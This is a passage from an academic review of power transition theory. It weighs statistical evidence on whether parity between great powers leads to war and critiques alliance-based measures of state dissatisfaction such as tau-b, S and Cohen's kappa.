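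China's rise looks much less steady at market prices. According to Statistics Times (2026), China's share of world output peaked at 18.5% in 2021 and fell to 16.6% by 2025. Layne (2018), in *The US–Chinese power shift and the end of the Pax Americana*, cited a prediction that China would overtake the United States on this measure by the early to mid-2020s. Cebr's *World Economic League Table*, based on 2024 figures, no longer forecast this within 15 years. Statistics Times gives 2026 growth rates of 4.16% for China and 2.10% for the United States. If those rates continued and prices and exchange rates did not change, China's output would reach 80% of America's in about ten years and equal it in about 21.

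The military figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States still outspent the next nine countries combined in 2024, though its lead was smaller than in 2003. This lead overstates the American advantage where a war is most likely, because Chinese soldiers and shipyards cost less and because, as Layne points out, the United States tries to project force into Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, while China concentrates on its own region.

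Spending more on defence may not be the best way for a leading power to preserve its lead. The "Thucydides trap" is the popular name for the idea that a rising power and a fearful leader tend to end up at war. In *A New Thucydides Trap*, Swan (2026) thinks such a war has become less likely, and that the new trap is the leader's instinct to arm. Influence now depends heavily on technology and supply chains, and buying traditional weapons leaves less money for them. Swan examined three decades of American discretionary spending and argued that prioritising defence over industrial technology helped China advance in rare earths, solar panels, batteries and scientific leadership.

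Swan's argument resembles Waltz's warning that dominant powers wear themselves out, but Swan blames neglected investment where Waltz blames excessive commitments. The argument is hard to establish from one country's budget, because nobody knows whether Congress would have spent the Pentagon's money on batteries instead. China's subsidies also did much to build its solar industry. Swan's argument is more persuasive as a warning about future spending than as an explanation of China's rise.

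Scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2023) argues that it is, with the United States safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. Joshua Shifrinson replied, in an exchange reproduced by the Cato Institute, that the balancing already under way shows the world is no longer unipolar. His test seems too generous, since a weak coalition can try to balance and fail, as Rome's opponents did.

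A follower of Waltz would say these figures show the balance Waltz expected, though it has arrived late. In 2000 Waltz named China as a candidate to become a second great power, and he would probably have welcomed one as a restraint on the first. His theory has more trouble explaining the behaviour of China's neighbours. Japan, Australia and India have drawn closer to the United States, although it is still the stronger power by two of the three measures in the table. They seem to fear a strong state nearby more than a stronger one across an ocean.

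In power transition theory, whether the most dangerous years are still ahead depends on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, China's output is still below 80% of that of the United States, the threshold for parity, so those years have not yet come and may never come. At purchasing-power parity, US output has fallen to about 73% of China's, which is also below the threshold. By that measure, China overtook the United States around the middle of the 2010s, and no war followed. An Organskian would then have to argue that China was more satisfied than it seemed, or that purchasing-power parity is the wrong measure of national power.

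Hegemonic stability theorists have better reason to use market exchange rates, because a leader lends abroad and buys other countries' exports at those rates. By that measure the United States can still afford Kindleberger's tasks, though it may not be willing to do them. Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, thought the United States could keep its military lead for a long time if it accommodated China's economic growth, but that it would frequently fight wars with smaller states.

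In Copeland's theory, the risk of preventive war depends heavily on which economic figures American leaders believe. He considered a state's position most dangerous when it had a large military lead but a smaller and slower-growing economy, and the United States is in that position if the economies are compared at purchasing-power parity. At market prices, the American economy is 50 percent larger than China's, and its relative decline of the 2010s has at least paused, so leaders who trusted those figures would have much less reason to consider preventive war.

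## The statistical record on parity and war

Whether China has reached 80% of American power matters only if parity has usually led to war. Organski's original argument relied on a few cases from the 1930s. He and Kugler made the first systematic test in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of "contenders", the great powers strong enough to compete for leadership of the international system, over periods of about twenty years. They measured power by gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP.

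| Relative power of the two contenders | Cases | Major wars |
|---|---|---|
| One preponderant | 4 | 0 |
| Parity, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Parity, with overtaking | 10 | 5 |

All five wars broke out in pairs where one state was overtaking the other. Organski and Kugler concluded that an overtaking is necessary for a major war between contenders but not sufficient, since half of the overtakings passed peacefully.

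Twenty cases are enough to support some conclusions but not others. For each comparison below, the last column gives the probability that all five wars would fall in the first group if they were distributed at random among the cases.

| Comparison | Wars in each group | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking against all other cases | 5 in 10, 0 in 10 | 1.6% |
| Parity with overtaking against parity without | 5 in 10, 0 in 6 | 5.8% |
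| All parity against preponderance | 5 in 16, 0 in 4 | 28% |

Luck therefore probably does not explain the link between overtaking and war. But Organski and Waltz disagreed mainly about whether parity is more dangerous than preponderance, and four cases of preponderance are too few to settle that. Even if a quarter of preponderant pairs went to war, a sample of four would have a 32% chance of including no wars.

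The 1.6% figure is also too low, because it treats the cases as independent. The five cases came from four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. In *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), the political scientist Steve Chan questioned whether the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars belong in the test. In *Roundtable XII-2*, a set of reviews of Chan's book by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), Levy agreed with him because none of the states that fought those two wars wanted to challenge Britain or the global order. If each of those wars accounts for one case, dropping both leaves three cases of war in eight overtakings, and the probability of getting that result by chance rises to about 7%.

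### Before or after the overtaking

Researchers still disagree about when war breaks out during a power transition. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack shortly before it drew level with the dominant power. The data in *The War Ledger* suggested that challengers had attacked after passing the dominant power. In 1983 the political scientist William Thompson repeated the test using naval strength instead of GNP and found that challengers had attacked before passing it.

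Both results could be right, since a country usually gets rich before it builds a large navy. In 1914 Germany's economy was, by common estimates, slightly larger than Britain's, but its navy was much smaller. A researcher who measures power by economic output would therefore find that the First World War began after Germany had overtaken Britain, while one who counts battleships would find that it began before Germany had done so.

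By 2000, supporters of power transition theory had not settled how an overtaking affects the risk of war. As Levy points out, Tammen and colleagues wrote that overtakings create the conditions for war because the challenger then expects a fair chance of winning, but a few pages later they wrote that, according to the latest research, the risk rises before an overtaking and falls afterwards.

The timing matters partly because it bears on who starts the war. Organski called it foolish for a challenger to attack while still weaker. If most transition wars began before the overtaking, the pattern would fit Copeland's theory at least as well as Organski's.

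Tammen and colleagues thought a dominant power would hold back because a preventive war would break its own rules and might split its alliance. Levy doubted this, asking why allies who are content with the existing order would worry more about a broken norm than about a new power imposing a different order. He also thought both supporters and critics had paid far too little attention to the basic question of who attacked first, and when.

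Patrick Rhamey, who defended the theory in the same set of reviews, replied that the timing of wars is not part of its core. That is a fair point about the theory's logic, but a government still needs an answer if it wants to know which years are dangerous. The theory's supporters have given several answers to that question.

### Later tests on the great powers

Houweling and Siccama's *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988) raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure. It studied all the major powers from 1816 to 1975, using an index of power by Charles Doran and Wes Parsons, and found that overtaking was a strong predictor of war for the whole group. This mattered because Organski and Kugler had found the pattern only among contenders, so it might have depended on which states they had put in that category.

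However, Houweling and Siccama had changed the method, the measure and the list of states at the same time, so it was unclear which change had produced the stronger result. De Soysa, Oneal and Park (1997), in *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities*, reran the analysis with CINC and with GDP, and varied the list of major powers. They found substantial support for the theory, but the strength of that support depended heavily on the measure and the cases. Adding one state to a list of six great powers raises the number of pairs from 15 to 21, so deciding whether to include Italy, for example, can change more than a quarter of the sample.

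Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, offered a different reason to fear parity. Nobody can measure power exactly, so when two states are nearly equal, each can believe that it would win. Moul studied the European great powers, which fought six wars against each other in those years, from the Crimean War to the Second World War. Moul measured power by combining iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and troops, with an allowance for the cost of moving an army to the battlefield. The evidence supported the idea that great powers fight as they approach parity, provided they are not separated from each other.

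Prussia and Austria illustrate the pattern. Moul's figures excluding energy use put Prussia at 65% of Austria's strength in 1860 and 95% in 1865, and the two went to war in 1866. But Prussia won in seven weeks, which suggests they were much less equal than the figures implied. This is consistent with Moul's explanation, which requires only that both governments could have expected to win.

Another explanation for the danger of parity does not require a dominant power, an international order or a dissatisfied challenger, so evidence that parity is dangerous cannot by itself confirm Organski's explanation. Few of the tests include dissatisfaction, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

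Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, criticized other researchers for mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear balances of terror, and for neglecting geography, alliances and some governments' inability to use their countries' resources. After correcting for these problems, Moul found very strong evidence that rough parity encouraged war between great powers that were already in a dispute. This finding concerns whether disputes escalate to war, so two great powers at parity might still have fewer disputes.

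### Adding the allies

Organski gave alliances little weight, but Woosang Kim brought them back into the theory, first for the period since 1816. In *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992), Kim then tested it on the years from 1648 to 1815, most of which Organski had excluded. He measured each great power's strength by its army, population and sea power, weighted equally, and adjusted for the support it could expect from states with similar alliances, whether or not it had a treaty with them.

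Kim found that war was most likely when the challenger and its supporters had caught up with the dominant power. If x is the weaker side's strength divided by the stronger's, his illustration of the effect is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.139x))

where p is the probability of war. When x rises from 0.15, the lowest value in the data, to 1, p rises from 62% to 96%. The figure of 62% should not be taken literally, because the formula leaves out every other influence and cannot give a result below 50%. The change in the odds is more informative, since it does not depend on that starting point. Full equality makes the odds of war about 14 times as high as they are at the lowest ratio.

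Kim's result is more awkward for balance-of-power theorists than the original one. They could dismiss a test that compared single states, because they expect weaker states to combine. Kim allowed for combinations and still found that equality was dangerous. They can reply that governments look for allies when they already expect a war, so the danger of war may produce evenly matched coalitions. Austria, for example, joined Russia and Prussia in 1813 to help win a war against Napoleon that was already under way.

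The sample has two other weaknesses. Kim counted a state as a great power only if it had at least 10% of the world's ocean-going naval strength, partly because he lacked naval data for the others. This left out Austria and Prussia, whose rivalry was central to European politics after 1740. Kim also acknowledged that his pairs were not independent. Ten of them came from 1800 to 1815, when most of the great powers' conflicts were part of the struggle with Napoleon. He therefore treated his significance tests as a rough guide to the strength of each relationship.

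Scholars disagree even about which wars to count. Kim noted that the Seven Years' War of 1756–1763 was a major war by Organski and Kugler's criteria, since it killed about 124,000 soldiers a year, more than the War of the Spanish Succession had. Gilpin did not count it as a hegemonic war. When a sample contains only a handful of wars, including or excluding one can noticeably change the result.

### Tests on ordinary pairs of states

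Looking beyond the great powers gives researchers many more cases. Lemke explained the reasoning for his regional hierarchies in *Toward A General Understanding of Parity and War* (1995). In 1996, Lemke and Werner compared the great powers with local hierarchies in South America. They used Correlates of War data and the usual 80% threshold for parity, and treated an unusually fast military build-up as a sign that a challenger was committed to changing the status quo. War was more likely when the two states were at parity and when the challenger was building up its forces.

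Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, questioned whether parity caused such results. New states tend to appear in clusters, as they did in South America in the early nineteenth century and Africa around 1960. Neighbours that become independent together often have similar resources, and they may also have unsettled borders to fight over. Parity and conflict could therefore be correlated even if neither caused the other.

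Gibler studied pairs of states from 1816 to 2001 and found that controlling for the conditions under which states had entered the system removed the statistical relationship between parity and the start of a militarised dispute. He used several indicators of those conditions, and each one alone was enough to remove it. He also found no relationship between parity and war. This is a serious problem for Lemke's regional version of the theory, since South America is a clear example of states that became independent in a cluster.

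Gibler's explanation is less of a problem for Organski's original version of power transition theory. It depends on the fact that most states' relative power hardly changes. Organski was interested in the few large countries whose power changed a great deal, so a finding about countries like Peru and Ecuador is weak evidence about Germany and Britain.

Hegre (2008) pointed out in *Gravitating toward War* that large and powerful countries have more means and more reasons to fight. In a large sample, many of the most unequal pairs include a small state that has little contact with the other, so inequality may not explain all of the peace between them. Hegre concluded that preponderance may reduce the risk of conflict, but that power itself raises it.

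A leading state that follows the advice to widen its lead could make conflict more likely, even if power transition theorists are right that unequal power reduces the risk. Suppose the state doubles its power while its rival's power stays the same. If the wider gap cuts the risk of conflict by 20% but the state's greater reach raises it by 30%, the risk ends up 4% higher, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

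The estimated effect of relative power on conflict tends to be much smaller than the effect of being neighbours, so a study that handles distance badly can easily get the effect of parity wrong.

*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that researchers have reached no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off disputes because they have neglected the "loss-of-strength gradient", the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for the way a state's usable power declines with distance from home. Suppose a state with 100 units of power loses 10% of its remaining power with every thousand miles. At 6,000 miles it can use about 53 units, only slightly more than a local state with 50. Most researchers would classify the pair as very unequal, although the two would be close to parity in a war on the weaker state's territory.

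### What the capability ratio misses

All these tests assume that comparing resources indicates who would win. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) checked this in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* and found that the standard capability ratio predicted how militarised disputes ended barely better than random guessing. Their own machine-learning measure did about ten times better.

The capability ratio predicts dispute outcomes poorly, partly because many disputes end in stalemate however strong the two sides are, and because a government may back down over an issue it cares little about even when it could win a war. Still, if the ratio is such a poor guide to who would prevail, two states that are equal on paper may not believe they are equal. Random measurement error usually makes a real relationship look weaker, so some researchers who found no effect of parity may have missed one, although better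 data could also reverse a result.

Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues with their own measure and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that conflict was most likely when the state that benefited less from the status quo was preponderant. This supports Organski's view that a strong state with a small share of the benefits is dangerous, but not his view that the danger is greatest at parity. It also fits balance-of-power theory well, since the likely aggressor has a large advantage.

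The Carnegie Endowment (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that indices such as CINC have had mixed success in explaining the past, and that using them to forecast a state's ability to impose its will is a category mistake, because states exercise power within particular relationships. The United States, for example, had far more resources than North Vietnam and still failed to get the outcome it wanted. I think this objection is stronger against forecasts about a single pair of countries than against statistical studies. With enough cases, a crude measure can still reveal an average tendency, but there are too few cases involving great powers.

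### Whether transitions cause wars

In *Lost in transition*, Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino questioned the history behind the tests. They found that power transitions were remarkably rare and mostly peaceful. Transitions seldom resulted from differences in economic growth, and they more often resulted from war than caused it. The Second World War, for example, ruined Germany and Japan and left the Soviet Union as the second-strongest state in the world.

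If wars cause transitions, a study that matches the two within the same twenty-year period can mistake the effect for the cause. Researchers disagree about which came first even in the best-known cases. Lebow and Valentino also found that wars between rising and dominant powers were infrequent, and that neither side fought them mainly to revise or defend the international order. The finding about motives is the hardest for Organski's followers to accept, because the struggle over the international order distinguishes their theory from Moul's simpler account of miscalculation.

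A supporter can make a more modest claim. Tadeusz Kugler, another reviewer of Chan's book, wrote that the early theorists said only that war is most likely during a transition, not that transitions cause war. That version allows for many peaceful transitions, but it conflicts with some statements in *The War Ledger*, where Organski and Kugler treated an overtaking as a necessary condition for war between contenders. Levy thinks the stronger claim is wrong, because great powers have fought many wars without an overtaking. He adds that a cause can greatly raise the probability of war without being necessary or sufficient.

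The political scientist John Vasquez gave less weight to the distribution of power. In *The War Puzzle* (1993), he argued that most wars grow out of territorial disputes between neighbours, and that governments make war more likely when they respond with alliances, arms races and increasingly hostile crises. On this account, a shift in power is dangerous mainly when it affects rivals who already have a dispute. This would explain why the United States could overtake Britain peacefully once they had settled their main quarrels in the Americas, and why neighbours fight so much more often than distant states.

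DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged power transition theory by the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it. The adjustments are progressive if they lead to new predictions that prove correct, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. DiCicco and Levy thought the research had generally been progressive, and gave Lemke's regional hierarchies as a good example. They saw signs of degeneration in how the theory's supporters dealt with the timing of wars, who starts them, and how a shift in power leads to a decision to fight.

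Their mixed verdict still seems about right. In 2020 Levy found the same problems unresolved and attributed them to the theory's lack of an account of bargaining. Gibler's results have also made the regional extension look less successful than it did in 1999.

### The Thucydides Trap

Most people outside political science know these ideas through Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Spain's rise against Portugal, America's against Britain, the Soviet Union's against the United States, and Germany's against Britain and France since the 1990s. He used the record to warn that China and the United States could go to war unless their leaders worked hard to avoid it.

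Twelve wars in sixteen cases is a rate of 75%, but that figure depends on which cases were listed. Historians remember the rivalries that led to great wars and may overlook shifts in power that caused little trouble. Suppose there had been 30 such shifts, of which 12 led to war. If the list included all 12 wars but only four of the 18 peaceful cases, a true rate of 40% would look like 75%. To judge whether these shifts make war more likely, a reader would also need to know how often great powers fought when neither was rising, since they fought each other frequently in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

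Chan objects that Allison did not define or measure power precisely and left too little room for leaders' choices. He also disputes individual cases, and both he and Levy think Allison was wrong to present the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany, because German leaders were more worried about Russia. Levy, citing Thompson, adds that Allison combines contests for regional and global leadership in his list without asking whether the two kinds are equally dangerous.

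Chan called the American overtaking of Britain the one clear power transition in history. If that were true, a list of sixteen would shrink to one peaceful case. Levy thought this too strict. He pointed out that England replaced the Netherlands as the leading commercial and naval power in the seventeenth century, a transition that involved a series of wars, and that France had replaced Spain as the strongest power on the European continent by 1648.

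The peaceful American case is also less damaging to Organski than to Allison, because Organski expected war only if the rising state was dissatisfied, while Allison relied much more on the shift in power itself. Several reviewers therefore wanted to keep the two theories separate. Kugler complained that Allison had repackaged nearly seventy years of research without crediting it or matching its standards of definition and measurement. Refuting the Thucydides Trap does not automatically refute power transition theory, though Chan criticized both.

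Chan also worried that the idea could help bring about the war it describes. If American officials believe that China's rise will lead to conflict, they may treat China as an enemy and give it reasons to become one. Rhamey, who defended power transition theory against Chan on most points, agreed with him on this.

### From small disputes to world wars

Organski's theory is about wars for leadership of the international system, but most observations in the large studies have nothing to do with leadership. A militarised dispute can consist of a threat or a show of force. Britain and Iceland had several over fishing rights between the 1950s and the 1970s, with no realistic prospect of war. A study of such disputes can show whether unequal states confront each other less often, but not whether their confrontations are likely to escalate.

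Large samples can also give false confidence. Today's 190 or so countries form nearly 18,000 pairs a year, so a study covering several decades has hundreds of thousands of observations. Very few involve two states that could compete for world leadership. A model could describe the rest of the sample well and still be completely wrong about the pairs that interested Organski.

World wars are especially hard to fit into a dataset of pairs. Moul lists the First World War as four great powers against two, which turns one war into eight warring pairs. Belgium and Germany form another pair, a very unequal one, but Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 because it was on the way to France. A researcher who counts this pair as evidence that preponderance leads to war has misunderstood why the two countries fought. Gibler credits Marc Hutchison with the observation that most wars are fought between unequal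 states and coalitions, which is easy to miss when comparing two states at a time.

A finding about pairs may also fail to hold for the system as a whole. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey's 1972 study, the source of the CINC index, compared the amount of war between 1820 and 1965 with how unevenly power was spread among the major powers. In the nineteenth century there was less war when power was more evenly spread, as balance-of-power theorists would expect, but in the twentieth there was less when power was more concentrated. With only two centuries to compare, nobody can be sure whether the relationship changed or whether the two world wars dominated the later result.

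*Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) proposes a two-step explanation of world wars that begins with overtakings between pairs of states and then considers their effects on the whole system. Separating the two steps seems right, because the conditions that start a war may differ from those that make it spread. Austria-Hungary was far stronger than Serbia in July 1914, so parity between them cannot explain why they went to war. Alliances and the fears of the larger powers explain much better why the war spread.

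The type of system also matters. According to Levy, great powers have generally balanced against very strong states in Europe over the past five centuries, but rarely against the leading naval and commercial power. He thinks Organski's followers, by measuring power with GDP, have implicitly studied the global contest and neglected land armies. Levy considers balance-of-power theory a better starting point than power transition theory for explaining the outbreak of both world wars, because Germany mainly aimed to dominate the European continent.

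## Measuring dissatisfaction from alliance portfolios

Power transition theorists blame great wars on dissatisfied challengers, so a test that compares only power leaves out an essential part of the theory. It also cannot explain why Britain fought Germany but let the United States overtake it peacefully. Bussmann and Oneal (2007), in *Do Hegemons Distribute Private Goods*, point out that Organski and Kugler assumed that Germany disliked the existing order and the United States did not.

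That assumption is easy to make after the event. If a researcher calls a state dissatisfied because it went to war, the claim that dissatisfied states start wars is true by definition. A peaceful overtaking could not count against the theory either, because the researcher would call the rising state satisfied. Testing the theory requires evidence of dissatisfaction from before the war. Organski and Kugler examined whether alliances were tightening or loosening, but they treated this mainly as a sign of how threatened leaders felt, and it had no significant relationship to the outbreak of war.

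### Turning treaties into a score

Most later researchers have also used alliances. A state's alliance portfolio is a row of numbers, one for each state in the system, showing its strongest commitment to that state: 0 for none, 1 for an entente (a promise to consult), 2 for a neutrality or non-aggression pact, and 3 for a defence pact. Two states with similar rows presumably want similar things. Bueno de Mesquita began comparing rows in 1975. Kim later applied this to power transition theory by comparing each state's row with the dominant power's, so that a state with the same allies as the dominant power counts as satisfied.

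Bueno de Mesquita used Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that measures whether two rankings agree. Suppose A has a stronger tie to France than to Spain. If B does too, France and Spain form a concordant pair, and if B has the stronger tie to Spain, they form a discordant pair. Then

tau-b = (C − D) / √(P₁ × P₂)

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P₁ is the number of pairs to which A has unequal ties, and P₂ is the same number for B. The result runs from −1 to 1.

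In 1999 the political scientists Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected that tau-b compares rankings, when researchers want to compare commitments. Suppose A has defence pacts with four states, B has only ententes with the same four, and neither has any other ties. Tau-b is a perfect 1, although A has promised to fight and B only to talk. Signorino and Ritter proposed a measure called S, which in its simplest form is

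S = 1 − 2 × (sum of absolute differences) / (number of states × largest possible difference)

The rows in this example differ by 2 in four places, so if there are 20 states, S = 1 − 2 × 8 / (20 × 3) = 0.73. S is 1 when two rows are identical and −1 when they differ as much as possible in every place. S soon replaced tau-b as the standard measure.

### Agreement about strangers

Now suppose A has defence pacts with two of 20 other states, and B with two different ones. Researchers usually count a state as having a defence pact with itself, but this example leaves those entries out. A and B have no ally in common, but their rows differ in only four places, by 3 each time. S is therefore 1 − 2 × 12 / 60 = 0.6, which suggests their foreign policies are fairly similar.

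The formula for S counts the 16 states with which neither A nor B has an alliance as 16 cases of agreement. This is a problem, as Häge (2011) explained in *Choice or Circumstance*, since most pairs of states have no alliance, often because neither could do much to help the other. Luxembourg's lack of a defence pact with Bolivia, for example, reveals almost nothing about what Luxembourg wants.

Häge recommended correcting for the agreement that would arise by chance. For alliances he preferred Cohen's kappa:

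kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

In its simplest version, kappa uses only whether an alliance exists. A and B differ on four of the 20 states, a proportion of 0.20. Each is allied with 10% of the states, so if they had chosen their allies at random, the expected proportion would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.18, or about −0.11, which means that A and B have slightly less in common than chance would produce. Tau-b is also about −0.11, or −4/36, because there are four discordant pairs of states and no concordant ones, and A and B are each allied with exactly one member of 36 pairs.

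S also depends heavily on how many states exist. In the table, A and B keep the same four alliances while the number of other states changes.

| Other states in the system | S | Tau-b and kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 20 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| 200 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

A wave of decolonisation could therefore make A and B look almost identical on S even if neither changed its policy. Kappa also has a weakness, because it approaches zero as the number of states grows. Two states with rival allies then score nearly the same as two states that have no connection to each other.

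Häge found implausible scores for real countries as well. During the Cold War, Britain's S score with the Soviet Union was close to its score with the United States and sometimes higher. Britain's score with China was higher than with the United States throughout, although British and American troops had fought Chinese troops in Korea. Kappa ranks these countries in the order a historian would expect, with mostly negative scores for the Soviet Union and China.

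The choice of score can also change a study's conclusions. Häge repeated work by Erik Gartzke, who had argued in 2007 that economic development and open capital markets explain the peace usually credited to democracy. When Häge added S, calculated from United Nations General Assembly votes, to Gartzke's model of war, states with similar policies appeared significantly more likely to fight each other. One of the democracy measures also became significant, contrary to Gartzke's argument. With kappa in place of S, neither effect was significant.

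### Britain, Germany and the United States in 1914

Signorino and Ritter illustrated their measure with Germany and Russia just before the First World War. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reproduces their data for 20 European states, from which kappa can be calculated. The table adds two British pairs, using a rough coding in which Britain has ententes with France and Russia and a defence pact with Portugal. These pairs cover the same 20 states plus the United States, and every state counts as its own ally.

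| Pair in 1914 | Tau-b | S | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Britain and Germany | −0.23 | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| Britain and the United States | −0.11 | 0.65 | −0.08 |

All three measures put the United States closer to Britain than Germany was, as a power transition theorist would hope, but the American scores only reflect the country's lack of allies. Switzerland, which also had no allies, would have exactly the same scores with Britain. Britain and the United States had settled their main quarrels without forming an alliance, so the scores don't measure the improvement in their relations.

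This problem is worse when Britain is the dominant power, because Britain avoided lasting alliances with other great powers for much of the nineteenth century. A state could therefore resemble Britain just by having few allies. The measure makes more sense after 1945, when the United States built its order partly through alliances.

Signorino and Ritter suggested giving more weight to ties with powerful states. Weighting by CINC scores lowers S for Germany and Russia from 0.40 to −0.46, which is much more plausible for two countries about to fight. But a few large countries have most of the world's measured power, so the weighted score can depend on ties that matter little to the pair. For Israel and Jordan in 1950, it depends much more on their ties to India than on their ties to Egypt.

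### What an alliance reveals

A better formula would not help if alliances were poor evidence of what states want. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* argues that researchers use them mainly because the data exist. Only about 35% of the alliances in one large dataset include a promise of defence, while 56% include a promise not to attack each other, which states often make out of mutual distrust. After their pact of August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union had a stronger formal tie than Britain and the United States, which had no alliance.

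Italy was allied with Austria-Hungary from 1882 but wanted Austrian territory, and attacked Austria-Hungary in 1915. What treaties mean has also changed over time. Russia signed a non-aggression pact with Belize in 2018, though war between them was very unlikely.

Bussmann and Oneal defend the measure on theoretical grounds. They argue that since Organski's dominant power relies on powerful allies, membership of its alliance system should show which states support its order. This is a reasonable argument for NATO, but it assumes that governments sign treaties sincerely. Bussmann and Oneal acknowledge that earlier conflicts may shape both a state's alliances and its present risk of war. If France and Germany have different allies because they fought in 1871, their different alliances may predict another war without causing it.

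### What happened when satisfaction entered the models

Kim found that satisfaction, measured by the similarity of alliances, explained conflict better than the distribution of power did. If that is right, tests of parity alone have left out the more important part of the theory. But the same alliances also affected his measure of each great power's strength, so it is hard to separate the effects of power and satisfaction.

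In a formal model published in 1992, Kim and Morrow concluded that a rising state is generally more willing to fight the less it values the status quo, but they doubted that accumulated grievances cause major wars. They expected a state to press a demand as soon as it was strong enough to gain by it, and other states to make concessions as its power grew. If states expected the grievances to lead to a long and bloody war, fear should deter them from starting it. Kim and Morrow thought big wars usually begin as small ones that other great powers join. Their argument depends on the dominant state making concessions in time, and Gilpin thought a dominant state with an inflated reputation might refuse.

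Lemke and William Reed used the alliance measure in 1996 to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Two democracies, Britain and the United States, had built the international order, so Lemke and Reed reasoned that other democracies were satisfied with it and had little to fight about. Bruce Russett and John Oneal tested this explanation in 2001 and found that satisfaction did not explain the peace between democracies. The risk of a dispute depended strongly on the two states' forms of government and was unrelated to whether both were satisfied.

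Bussmann and Oneal asked whether states that support the dominant power get anything in return. Kindleberger's hegemon provides public goods, but Organski's dominant power is supposed to provide private goods, which it can give to its supporters and withhold from its rivals. Bussmann and Oneal measured closeness to the dominant power with a capability-weighted version of S, treating Britain as the dominant power until 1945 and the United States afterwards.

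| Possible benefit | Evidence | Result for states close to the dominant power |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Disputes with at least one military death, 1885–2001 | No less likely to be attacked |
| Victory | 196 observations of states that won or lost wars, 1816–1990 | More likely to win if attacked |
| Prosperity | Growth in income per head, 1960–1990 | No faster growth |

Without controls, Bussmann and Oneal found that states close to the dominant power were less likely to attack or be attacked. When they controlled for whether two states were neighbours, the lower risk of being attacked was no longer statistically significant. When they also controlled for factors such as distance, trade and form of government, both effects were close to zero.

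An increase of 0.5 in S multiplied an attacked state's odds of winning by about 3.7, but it did not significantly help a state that had started the war. This fits Organski's picture of a dominant power that protects its order and discourages aggression. It is unclear how the protection works, though, because states close to the dominant power did not receive more material help from their allies.

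Bussmann and Oneal concluded that both power transition and hegemonic stability theorists exaggerate the leading state's influence. I think their result for peace is weaker evidence against these theories than it looks. A dominant power often allies with countries in danger, as the United States did with South Korea after the Korean War. If alliances protect such countries, they may face only an average risk of attack, and a statistical test could find no benefit. The result for growth is harder to dismiss, since power transition theorists expect access to markets and loans to make the dominant power's allies richer.

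Some newer evidence suggests that the dominant power offers economic benefits. Ambrocio and Hasan (2021), in *Quid Pro Quo*, found that governments with closer political ties to the United States had better credit ratings and paid less to borrow, especially in poorer countries. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, studied 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020, a much broader record of cooperation than military alliances. They found that hegemons encourage treaty-making and that treaties between two countries tend to come before growth in their trade. Neither study shows that these benefits make a government satisfied.

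Those who accept the alliance measure cannot easily dismiss Bussmann and Oneal's results. If alliance similarity is too poor a measure to reveal the benefits of the existing order, Kim's results are doubtful too, because they rely on the same idea.

### Other signs of dissatisfaction

Lemke and Werner used fast military build-ups as a sign of dissatisfaction. Build-ups are expensive, so they reveal more about a government's intentions than a vague treaty does. But a government content with the existing order may also arm quickly if it expects an attack. Britain rearmed in the late 1930s to preserve the order, and a measure based on build-ups alone would make Britain look dissatisfied.

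*Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* includes similarity scores for 1946 to 2015 based on votes in the UN General Assembly, which cover a wide range of issues. Voting with or against another country has few consequences, so a government can use a vote to please an audience at home. The bigger problem for power transition theory is that the votes began in 1946, after all the major wars between contenders in *The War Ledger* had ended, so they cannot show whether any of the states that started those wars were dissatisfied.

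Gibler and Kang, in *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, compared several leading indicators and found little correlation among them, although the indicators should correlate if they all measure satisfaction well. Which states count as dissatisfied can therefore depend on the indicator a researcher chooses.

Gibler and Kang proposed measuring dissatisfaction by the interest rate a government pays on its debt, and found that this predicted the expected behaviour of satisfied and dissatisfied states better than the other measures did. Ambrocio and Hasan's results give this idea some support, since they link cheaper credit to good relations with the United States. However, lenders also charge more when they expect a government to default or go to war, so interest rates might predict conflict well because investors are good at anticipating it, whatever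 the government thinks of the international order.

Territorial claims are more direct evidence of a dispute, because governments usually state them openly and well before a war, so researchers don't have to infer them from alliances. After 1871, many people in France wanted to recover Alsace and Lorraine from Germany, but France could hold this serious grievance without objecting to Britain's leadership in trade or at sea. Territorial claims may therefore predict wars well while supporting Vasquez's explanation of war more than Organski's.

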